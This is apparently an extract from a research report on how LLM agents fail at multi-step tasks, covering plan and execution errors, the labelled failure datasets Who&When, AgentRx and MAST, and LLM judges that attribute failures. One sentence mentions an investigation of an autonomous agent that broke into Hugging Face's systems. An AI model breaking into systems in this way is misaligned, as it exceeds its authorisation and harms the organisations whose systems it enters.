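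### Calls that come before their inputs

The welding tools returned a plausible value when the agent used them in the wrong order, but the environment in *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) rejects such calls, so the researchers could count them. Its travel-planning tools accept only certain types of data, which earlier tools have to produce. For example, an agent that has searched for destinations can't apply the second filter before the first. The prompt stated the correct order.

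The tools also have randomly assigned prices and come both singly and in bundles. The agent is supposed to find the cheapest route to the goal. The table shows results for six of the ten models on 381 tasks of five steps each.

| Model | Premature calls | Wrong tool names or arguments | Correct final answer | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 | 93.6% | 59.8% |
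| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 19 | 90.6% | 33.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 | 87.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 | 90.3% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 347 | 19 | 63.3% | 9.7% |

The percentages exclude attempts that never reached the goal, and the last column excludes rejected calls. GPT-4o almost always formed its calls correctly but often made them too early. About 90% of its completed attempts still gave the right answer, because it could try again after a rejected call with little penalty. Someone labelling the first mistake in each of these logs would flag many calls that had no effect on the outcome.

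Qwen3-32B made no premature calls but found the cheapest route only a third of the time, so an agent can put its calls in a valid order and still plan badly. Planning also got worse when conditions changed partway through a task. Banning a tool altered the best route more than changing prices did, but the price changes hurt performance more. GPT-5's rate of finding the cheapest route fell by about 20 percentage points after price changes, compared with 5 to 10 points after a ban. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent is told about a ban but has to notice new prices itself.

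### Operations that fail in a crowded context

An agent may also make the right calls in the right order and then mishandle the results. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) examined 142 failed attempts by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 at tasks such as changing flight bookings and retrieving medical records. One agent collected all the relevant handling times for a set of customer-service cases but got their average wrong. Given only the list of times, the model consistently calculated the average correctly. The models could also apply an airline's ticket-change rules when shown them in isolation.

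The models could therefore perform these operations. Song and colleagues attribute the failures to distraction by other content in the context, such as instructions and old tool results. That is plausible, but the isolated prompt also specifies the operation and supplies exactly the right numbers, so an agent that had averaged the wrong subset of cases would pass the isolated test too.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested distraction more directly. Qwen3-8B, a small model run without its reasoning mode, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to add two numbers and write down how many records it had processed so far. The count was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps). When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but errors in processing the current record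 stayed below 1%.

So the irrelevant text caused errors in a value that the model had to carry forward from its own earlier answers, but had little or no effect on its work with numbers in the current message. This is compatible with the failed averages, since those agents were using results from earlier in the attempt. Relevant text also did harm. When Serval listed the codes of earlier records to help the model spot duplicates, the count again failed in all 20 runs.

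Stating the correct count before each message prevented the damage. In a later test with the irrelevant text, none of 20 runs with this reminder had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 without it. Song and colleagues made similar changes to their agents' tools. The command for changing folders reported the new folder, and a shop's product search also returned the products sorted by price. With the same models, success rates rose by an average of 7% on tasks the team had not used to design these changes.

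Removing one cause of failure did not guarantee success, as with the two errors in trajectory D. In the medical tasks, ten GPT-4.1 attempts originally failed because the agent missed relevant records. After the change, no attempts failed for that reason, but four attempts failed because the agent gathered so much data that it reached its token limit.

### Carrying out a plan that is already right

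In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examine how often agents fail when they have nothing to plan. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They gave a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each English word in a list. In every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the necessary knowledge, so only execution could fail.

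If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. The length at which it succeeds with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps, so a gain that looks negligible on a short test lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same odds.

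The models did much worse than their first steps suggested. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first addition, yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier turns did not cause this decline.

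*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) describes a similar test with tool calls. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a standard algorithm that converts a text into a short code. This takes 196 calls in a prescribed order, and the model has to carry four large numbers from one round to the next. The instructions gave the whole procedure, and the tools did the arithmetic exactly.

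Of 105 logged runs with one hosting provider, 71 never produced a code, including some development runs that the team stopped. Of the other 34, 21 were correct. The most common original mistake was mixing up the four numbers after a round, which made the arguments of the following calls wrong. Seven long runs, all unsuccessful, jumped from round 39 to round 48, so agents can make order errors even when given the correct order.

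MD5 makes it easy to separate an original error from inherited ones. Pai and Xian inserted the first wrong value of a run into an otherwise correct calculation to see what code that mistake alone would produce. They report that each failed run had a single original error, whose effects then spread.

In another version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the exact tools. Even when the researchers corrected every arithmetic result as it came back, runs still failed if the first copy had already mixed up its numbers.

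### Errors that stay in the context

Accuracy fell from turn to turn in the addition task, possibly because the growing text made the task harder or because the model's own mistakes led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100.

Length alone reduced the smaller models' accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a completely correct history. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and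 that a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

A mistake at step 5 may raise the chance of another at step 40. This complicates credit assignment because someone reading the log would see two independent errors, even though correcting the first might have prevented the second.

Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped models without a reasoning mode, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

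Later work found that reasoning models are not always immune to errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 of them on mathematics, science, code and puzzles with failed attempts in the context, and reports lower performance for both small and frontier models, though the frontier models lost less. The new solutions resembled the failed ones, and labelling a failed attempt as incorrect generally did not prevent this. The results probably differ from those on the addition task because a model can reuse parts of a failed attempt at the same problem, whereas an old total is useful only as a starting point.

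*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions, with randomly chosen wrong answers placed in the conversation. The models often repeated these answers, and more often as the number of mistakes grew. Because the wrong answers were random, the repetition can't simply reflect errors the models would have made anyway.

In the ledger task, Serval raised the model's recorded count by 10 once during each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one to the wrong number. This is an inherited error, since each later addition was correct. When a statement of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

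Deleting the history does not always help, because an agent may need it. Pai and Xian found that when the hosting software removed gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning during the MD5 task, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 of the 196 calls.

### Choosing the formula or method

An early choice of formula is a good test of plan errors because every later step depends on it. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for financial figures such as IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. The agent has to choose a formula, find the data on the web, calculate the ratio for each year and pick the lowest. Most systems scored above 70% on formulas, but the best system got about 40% of final answers right.

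The researchers then gave three agents both the correct formula and the data. Accuracy on company accounts and economic statistics generally rose above 80% and was often close to 100%. It remained much lower on harder questions about share-price indicators, which require calculations over moving time windows. Yang and colleagues conclude that finding data is the main obstacle. This test alone can't establish that, because it supplied the formula and the data together, but the high formula scores support it. So does a review of 300 failures, in which a wrong formula was the first error in only 8.6% of cases.

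Other financial tests suggest the opposite. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) attributes 35 of 50 wrong answers to a wrong formula or contract rule and only seven to faulty calculation. Its questions depend on the terms of credit-card contracts, so models have more chances to misapply a rule and don't need to search the web for company accounts. The effect of difficulty also depends on what makes a question hard. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) found more wrong formulas on harder problems, but formula scores hardly changed in the tests by Yang and colleagues, whose harder questions added comparisons and filters to the same set of indicators.

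Better agents seem to make a larger share of their mistakes before the calculation starts. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has agents build financial spreadsheets, misreading the task or poor professional judgement accounted for 85% of the wrong results from Claude and GPT agents. For weaker agents the share was 52%, and most of the rest were errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet, which the stronger agents rarely made.

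These comparisons depend on what researchers count as a plan. *DAComp* (2025) describes one data-analysis agent that left out two required data sources and so analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Another agent used the wrong formula for the average price per unit. *DAComp* classifies the first as a planning failure and the second as a deviation in execution, although a wrong formula is a plan error under this report's definition.

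The cleanest experiment would supply only the correct formula and leave everything else to the agent. *XFinBench* (2025) comes fairly close, since it gave models the correct financial concepts for each question. Most of the calculations that still failed had reasoning errors, such as rounding, that the extra knowledge could not fix. For scientific data, *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a test in which the agent chooses a statistical method, runs the analysis and reports whether to reject the hypothesis. An earlier test, StatQA, covers only the choice of method, using multiple-choice questions. Running both kinds of test on the same problems would help separate a bad choice of method from a bad analysis.

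Giving a model part of the right answer can be worse than giving it nothing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on whether a situation was reachable, with increasing amounts of correct help. The model scored 55.4% without help, 36.9% with partial help and 70.0% with complete help. So if an agent does worse after a developer adds a correct but incomplete plan, the agent's own plan may still have been flawed.

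### When there is more than one good plan

All of these experiments rely on knowing what a correct attempt looks like. The addition task has only one sequence of words to follow, and a model that departs from it will almost certainly get the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues point out that a real task may have several correct plans, so an agent could ignore the one supplied and still be right. Plans also differ in how many actions they require and how hard those actions are. Ajenifujah and colleagues exclude open-ended advice from their method because only a human or another model could grade it.

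These experiments also can't show how common plan errors are in ordinary use. The addition task has none because the researchers removed the need to plan, and the welding tools make order errors likely because they store only one weld. Such tasks can show that a fault exists and sometimes how to prevent it, but how often it occurs depends on the task.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) studied plans in software repair, which is closer to open-ended work. It compared coding agents that received a standard plan with agents that received no plan or an altered one. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a fix and check it. Agents without instructions still followed much of this plan, so "no plan" meant only that they had no written plan. Removing steps lowered the success rates of some models. But leaving out the reproduction step also let agents fix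 some problems that they had failed to fix with the full plan. The standard plan was sound, but the agents had failed on these problems mainly because they could not write a good test for the bug, which the plan required.

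## Failed trajectories with labelled causes

Researchers collect and read logs of agents' failed attempts at ordinary tasks, then label the cause of each failure to find out what usually goes wrong. Others use these labels as the correct answers when testing programs that diagnose failures automatically, so the labelling rules affect much of the later work.

### One agent and one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that several later ones build on. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which LLM agents with different roles work on a task together. The tasks came from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of real-world questions that agents answer by browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and their 126 logs have 5 to 10 entries each. The other 58 logs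 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 entries.

Each label names one responsible agent and one step, and gives a reason in plain words. The step is supposed to be the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the attempt. In the formal definition, correcting a mistake includes making all the later steps correct.

Correcting the later steps too changes which errors count as decisive. Trajectory D of the deposit example had no decisive error when only one step could change. Under this definition the formula is the decisive error, because correcting it also corrects the order of calls. The definition can also label a harmless mistake as decisive. Suppose an agent mistypes a search at step 2, notices, searches again and then ruins the task at step 9. If we correct step 2 and everything after it, the attempt succeeds, so step 2 is the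 decisive error.

Under the written guidelines, however, annotators first choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps. They could therefore label a serious mistake at step 8 instead of another agent's small mistake at step 3, although the formal definition favours the earlier step. The guidelines "allow for some subjectivity", and annotators have to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

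Three experts divided the logs among themselves, and each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. Since each log first went to a single expert, we don't know how often two experts would independently have picked the same step. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. The best automatic method the team tried found the labelled step only 14.2% of the time.

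### Mistakes that the agent never repaired

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wanted to exclude mistakes that the agent had recovered from. Their 170 failures include 39 from τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated retail customers, and 42 from Flash, a system that diagnoses incidents in cloud services. Another 44 are Magentic-One logs from Who&When, and the remaining 45 come from Who&When and an older collection, MAST.

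Annotators first marked every failure in a log, including those the agent later repaired. They then chose the earliest one the agent did not recover from and assigned it to one of nine categories. Choosing that failure is often difficult. In the 44 Magentic-One logs, they marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per attempt.

In one of the relabelled logs, Who&When attributed the failure to a step that the system had recovered from by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The attempt became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. A developer who followed the original label would have fixed a problem the system could already handle. One example doesn't show how many of Who&When's labels have this problem, but the formal definition permits such labels.

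The new rule is also ambiguous, because Barke and colleagues describe the critical step both as the first "unrecoverable" failure and as the first from which the agent "does not recover". These are different steps in trajectory C. The agent never recovered from reading the rate too early, but it could have read the rate again at any time before it answered, so the attempt became unrecoverable only with the final answer. The annotation instructions use "does not recover", which gives the more useful label.

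Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the logs to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.89 across the three pairs of annotators. Clear categories and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for ambiguous cases probably helped.

### Datasets that record several errors

Other teams classify errors without trying to reduce a failure to one step. TRAIL (2025) records the location and category of each error in traces of agents working on GAIA and SWE-bench. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRAIL contains 148 traces and 841 errors, almost six per trace. MAST (2025) sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes as covering coordination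 and system design. AgentErrorBench, which accompanies *AgentDebug*, classifies errors by the part of the agent that produced them.

MegaRCA-Mix again assigns each failure a single cause, but it allows more kinds of cause. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had people label the first consequential error in 50 failures by recent agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The fault can lie with the model, the program that runs it, the environment or the grader. The grader category covers cases such as the correct CORE-Bench answers that a faulty grader rejected.

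| Dataset | Logs | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failures on GAIA and AssistantBench | One agent, one step and a reason |
| AgentRx | 170 failures from four collections | All failures, with one critical step in one of nine categories |
| TRAIL | 148 traces from GAIA and SWE-bench | Location and category of each error |
| MAST | More than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks | Any of 14 failure types |
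| AgentErrorBench | Failures on ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA | Errors of memory, reflection, planning, action or the system |
| MegaRCA-Mix | 50 failures from a mixture of benchmarks | First consequential error and the component at fault |

Even a list of several steps can be too precise a label for some failures. *BenchTrace* (2026) labels a range of steps, because what it calls strategy failures develop gradually. In one example, an agent goes back and forth between two locations without making progress. No single move is the mistake, since each would have been reasonable if the agent had made it only once.

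Pitre and colleagues also list a 289-trace benchmark by In and colleagues (2026), which addresses the limits of looking for a single root cause.

### Where plan errors and order errors go

None of these teams labelled the deposit trajectories, but their definitions suggest how they would label B and C. For TRAIL, MAST and AgentErrorBench, the table uses only the broadest categories.

| Scheme | B: simple interest instead of compound | C: rate read before loading the account |
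|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The step that chose the formula | The step that read the rate |
| AgentRx | Wrong plan | Departure from a correct plan |
| TRAIL | Reasoning or planning | Planning and coordination |
| AgentErrorBench | Planning | Planning, action or memory |
| MAST | System design or verification | System design or verification |

AgentRx separates the two most clearly. Its annotators ask whether the plan itself was correct. B's plan was incorrect, so B falls under "intent–plan misalignment". C falls under "instruction/plan adherence failure", whose checklist includes skipped and reordered actions. However, if C's log contained a written plan to read the rate and then load the account, that plan would be wrong and C would belong in the same category as B. An annotator may therefore have to guess at a plan that the agent never wrote down.

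MAST doesn't separate planning failures from tool failures, because it was made to study how agents work together. Its broad categories are system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. For a single agent, both B and C fit most naturally under verification, because nobody checked the answer.

Other schemes also disagree on how to classify planning failures. *MemGen* (2025) counts steps in the wrong order as planning failures and has a separate category for calls that the software can't parse. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) treats even an invalid choice of tool as a planning problem. *AgentCompass* (2025) groups planning failures with failures to self-correct after an error, under "reflection gaps".

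*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures by where they appear in the trajectory, into reasoning, control flow and action. C fits better under "insufficient context", a reasoning failure, than under control flow, because nothing in the model's input showed which account was active. The control flow types listed are loops and stopping too early or too late. The "insufficient context" label also suggests a repair, which is to show the agent the active account.

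### Rules for separating order from parameters

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most exact rules for telling order errors from call errors. They tested 19 models on 1,638 tasks with simulated users, most of whom made things difficult, for instance by leaving out details or changing their minds. An attempt succeeds only if a program confirms that the model made the necessary calls, followed any required order among them, and left the correct data stored at the end. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 37.3% of the time.

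For four of the models, an LLM then sorted every failure. It applied the following rules in order and stopped at the first match.

1. If the agent used a forbidden tool, the failure is an unauthorized call.
2. If a required change to the data is missing and the agent changed nothing, it stopped too early.
3. If a required change is missing but the agent made others, it completed only part of the task.
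4. If the agent broke a required order, or did not make a required lookup with an accepted tool, the tool sequence is incorrect.
5. If only the stored values are wrong, the parameters are incorrect.

Suppose the deposit agent also has to save the balance to the customer's record, and the task requires it to load the account before reading the rate. Trajectory C then matches rule 4. Trajectory B makes all its calls in the right order but saves 11,500 instead of 11,576.25, so it matches rule 5. The rules have no category for a wrong plan, so B's plan error is counted as a parameter error. Trajectory D also matches rule 4, and its wrong formula does not appear in the statistics.

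An incorrect tool sequence was the most common failure for all four models. The order of the rules affects this result in both directions. An attempt with a sequence error and a wrong value counts only as a sequence error, but one with a sequence error and a missing change counts only as incomplete. Rule 4 also covers some attempts in which the agent chose the wrong lookup tool, which this report classifies as a call error.

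A larger problem is that success also requires the correct order, so an agent can fail for its order alone even when the data stored at the end is exactly right. In CostBench, GPT-4o usually reached the right answer despite making many premature calls. Under this stricter standard, many of those attempts could have counted as failures caused by order errors.

### Shares of plan and tool errors

AgentRx gives the most useful breakdown because it applies the same categories to several kinds of agent. For four of the nine categories, the table shows the share of failures in each collection whose critical step fell into that category.

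| Critical failure | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | MAST and Who&When sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Departure from instructions or a correct plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invalid tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Misinterpreted tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

An invalid call was the critical failure in only one of the 170 logs, but call errors may matter more than this count suggests. The category covers only malformed calls, which usually produce an error message, so the agent can try again. A request for customer 118 instead of 181 is valid and would go into another category, perhaps "invention of new information".

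Flash had no wrong plans, probably because its agents follow a written troubleshooting guide. In τ-bench, the largest category, with a third of the failures, was requests that did not give the agent enough information, which is neither a planning nor a tool-use error. In Magentic-One, a fifth of the failures came from safety policies or access restrictions that blocked the agent.

The share of failures due to each cause depends heavily on the tasks, even when the model stays the same. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had gathered the necessary information but not used it correctly in 88% of its failures on retail tasks, 75% on airline tasks, 60% on file-system tasks and 33% on tasks in a customer-records system. An average of these four figures would mainly reflect how many tasks of each kind the team had included.

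Differences in categories can have an even greater effect. Pitre and colleagues studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. An LLM did most of the labelling, and a debate could have any number of labels. They found errors in the use of tools or evidence in 1,430 debates (45%).

| Tool or evidence error | Debates |
|---|---|
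| Failed to find the needed evidence or to match it to the question | 715 |
| Relied on weak or invented evidence | 567 |
| Ignored a result or did not share it | 300 |
| Misread a result | 14 |

Misread results appear in 0.4% of these debates, but "misinterpretation of tool output" was the critical failure in about 31% of AgentRx's logs. Better reading by the debating agents is unlikely to explain all of this roughly seventyfold gap. Many of them had no tools, and Pitre and colleagues use several similar labels for a mistake that an AgentRx annotator would call misinterpretation. They found reasoning errors in 1,390 debates (43%), and their scheme has no separate category for planning.

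The percentages also refer to different things. Each failure in AgentRx has one label, so the shares can add up to 100%, whereas the six broad categories for debates add up to more than 300%. In TRAIL, one can count errors instead of traces, which gives a trace with ten errors ten times the weight of a trace with one.

Some logs would count twice in a combined total, since 89 of AgentRx's 170 logs come from Who&When or MAST. The agents also run on different models across datasets. Those that an algorithm assembled for Who&When ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their mistakes may be a poor guide to those of the agents in MegaRCA-Mix.

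*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) derives one taxonomy of agent failures from 27 papers. A shared set of categories would help future studies, but comparing the existing percentages would require relabelling the old logs.

### Tool errors in successful attempts

Most of these datasets contain only failures, which makes it hard to tell whether a common error is also harmful. Pitre and colleagues therefore had an LLM look for errors in 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91% of them. Tool and evidence errors appeared in 39% of the successes and 38% of comparable failures, and reasoning errors in 35% of both.

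The failed debates stood out because agents kept to a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of them, compared with 8% of successful debates. Part of this gap is expected, because agents that correct a wrong interpretation tend to reach the right answer. The team also used a different prompt for the successes and interprets only the large gaps. Still, we can infer very little from a tool error in one of these logs about whether the debate failed, let alone why.

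This supports AgentRx's decision to ignore mistakes that the agent repaired. It also makes any single label harder to defend, since a failure requires both a mistake and that no agent corrects it. If one agent misreads a table and three others accept its figure, an annotator can reasonably blame either the misreading or the acceptance. For this reason, Pitre and colleagues advise against treating their labels as definitive causes.

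People agree less when they can choose several labels. Three annotators each labelled 200 of the failed debates. Their agreement, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number any of them used, was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. These figures are not comparable with AgentRx's kappa of 0.89, which corrects for chance and measures agreement on a single label.

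### Judging a cause without a rerun

Labelled logs can show which mistakes agents make, where the mistakes become visible and how common they are in a particular collection, but not whether a different step would have changed the result. The formal definition in Who&When describes an intervention in which a step is changed to see whether the result changes, but the annotators only imagined doing this. If three annotators agree, they have imagined the same outcome, perhaps because they share the same wrong idea of how a tool works.

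Chance adds to the difficulty. Huo and colleagues point out that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next even though the system hasn't changed, so a developer may not know whether a failure reflects a real defect. An annotator with only one log cannot tell. The agent in trajectory C chooses the right order half the time, but this log looks the same as one from an agent that always gets the order wrong.

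Long logs are hard for people to analyse, as well as for models. The median log in MegaRCA-Mix is 286,000 tokens long, compared with 2,400 in the shorter part of Who&When. Raj and colleagues describe an investigation of an autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each new pass they found evidence they had missed before. Raj and colleagues therefore expect some errors in their human labels.

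They also note that many commercial models hide their reasoning, so a mistake made there may show up in the log only through its later effects. In trajectory B, for example, the agent might choose simple interest in its hidden reasoning. The first visible sign would then be the formula in its request to the calculator, and an annotator could easily mistake the plan error for a call error.

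## Tests of automatic failure attribution

Experts take a long time to label logs such as those in Who&When, so developers would like a program to find the decisive error. The usual approach is to show the failed trajectory to an LLM, called the judge, and ask which agent and which step caused the failure. Researchers then compare the judge's answers with the human labels. Step accuracy is the share of logs in which the judge identifies the exact labelled step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the labelled agent. Agent accuracy is usually higher because most agents act several times, so the judge can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

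### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a judge to attribute a failure. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and picks an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to contain a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the mistake, until one step is left.

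A step-by-step judge doesn't have the later steps, so it may attribute the failure to a mistyped search that the agent recovered from. An all-at-once judge has the later steps but must pick one step out of a long text. Binary search needs only seven decisions to pick one of 128 steps, but a single wrong decision rules out the right step. If each decision independently has a 90% chance of being right, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

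The first results in the table are from 2025, with GPT-4o as a judge that did not know the correct answer to the task. Below them are the results for five newer models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these models in October 2026 by asking them directly for the step that caused the failure. The short logs come from systems that an algorithm assembled, and the long ones come from Magentic-One.

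| Judge | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess (2025) | 29.10% | 19.06% | 12.00% | 4.16% |
| GPT-4o, all at once (2025) | 51.12% | 13.53% | 53.44% | 3.51% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.02% | 15.31% | 32.75% | 8.77% |
| GPT-4o, binary search (2025) | 30.11% | 16.59% | 36.21% | 6.90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 61.90% | 50.79% | 57.14% | 25.00% |
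| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65.08% | 52.38% | 67.86% | 35.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 57.14% | 42.86% | 67.86% | 28.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 61.90% | 46.03% | 78.57% | 39.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 66.67% | 50.79% | 82.14% | 35.71% |

Whether GPT-4o beat chance at finding the step that caused the failure in short logs depends on how chance is calculated. By the 2025 figures, it did worse than chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts chance at 12.1% for the same logs, close to what their average length of 8.7 steps would suggest. By that figure, GPT-4o did slightly better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to 0%.

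The 2026 models are clearly better, but the test sets are small. The percentages correspond to 63 short and 28 long logs, so GPT-5.6 Sol found the step in 32 short logs and 7 long ones, and Opus 5 in 32 and 10. On the long logs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 21% to 54% for Opus 5 and about 13% to 43% for Sol, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is better. The long logs may also have been easier than the name suggests. Zheng and colleagues report that these logs averaged 29 steps, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report an average of 52 for the full set.

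The weak judges of 2025 were still somewhat useful in aggregate. Across the long logs, each of the three methods most often picked the agent that human annotators also blamed most often. A developer who only wants to know which agent to work on next could use such a judge even if it is too weak to diagnose individual failures.

### Following an error through the log

Judges often attribute a failure to the step where it becomes visible instead of the one where it began. *DeFA* describes a method that maps how the steps depend on one another before attributing the failure to any of them.

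1. Link each step to the later steps that use it. Some links follow from the format of the log, such as those between a tool request and its result. An LLM finds the others, such as a calculation that uses a number retrieved earlier.
2. List the steps that may conflict with what the task requires.
3. Trace where each suspicious step got its information, and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error. This produces a second graph, which shows how errors spread.
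4. Compare the steps in the second graph and choose the decisive error.

If the log is long, the LLM works on one segment at a time, with summaries of the other segments beside it.

In one Who&When log, the agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The table correctly listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the second agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, and the final answer repeated this error. DeFA connected the three steps, found the missing film in the table and attributed the failure to step 16, which matched the human label.

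Using GLM-5.2, DeFA named the labelled step in 52.7% of all 184 Who&When logs. The best of seven competing methods, ErrorProbe, reached 43.5% with the same model. The links between steps seem to matter a good deal, since accuracy fell to 40.2% when the team kept the same candidate steps but hid the links from the final comparison. The candidates included the labelled step in 83.2% of logs, so in about 30% of logs DeFA picked the wrong step even though the labelled one was among the candidates. In logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA named the labelled step only 17.2% of the time.

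DeFA's diagnoses were still useful. Trace2Skill is a program that turns an agent's past attempts into written advice for later ones. When the team replaced Trace2Skill's failure analysis with DeFA's, accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the initial advice. This is only indirect evidence that DeFA finds the exact step that caused a failure, because advice can be good without identifying that step.

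### Checking each step against rules

AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of rules the agent broke. An LLM first writes general rules from the tools' documentation and any policy the agent has to follow. At each step, it adds rules based on the task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a test and a condition for when it applies. Code runs the tests that compare numbers or check formats, and an LLM runs those that depend on meaning. The judge then reads the trajectory, the broken rules and the evidence for each, and picks the critical step and its category. It may ignore a broken rule that did no harm.

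For example, after a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, AgentRx generated a rule that counted the options in the tool's reply and found that the number was wrong. In the deposit task, a rule requiring the agent to load the customer's account before reading a rate would flag trajectory C at the right step, if the LLM generated that rule.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx locates the critical step 75% better on average than earlier work, represented by an adapted Who&When prompt. A more informative baseline is the same judge, GPT-5, reading the trajectory without AgentRx's evidence. The table gives the best AgentRx setting for each collection.

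| Collection | Median steps | Step accuracy, judge alone | Step accuracy, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| MAST and Who&When sample | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gains range from 2 to 13 percentage points, but they are somewhat overstated because the best setting varies. On Flash, the best setting used no broken rules, only a checklist of questions about each category. The cheaper version, which writes all its rules at once, raises the cost of a diagnosis from $0.05 to $0.18.

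This study also comes closest to separating plan errors from other errors. For the 39 failures in τ-bench, Barke and colleagues report how often the judge named the right category in three runs, first with the checklist alone and then with the broken rules added. The table shows the four largest categories.

| Labelled cause | Failures | Checklist only | Checklist and broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
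| Wrong plan | 6 | 5.6% | 61.1% |
| Departure from instructions or a correct plan | 8 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Misinterpreted tool output | 8 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Too little information from the user | 13 | 0% | 0% |

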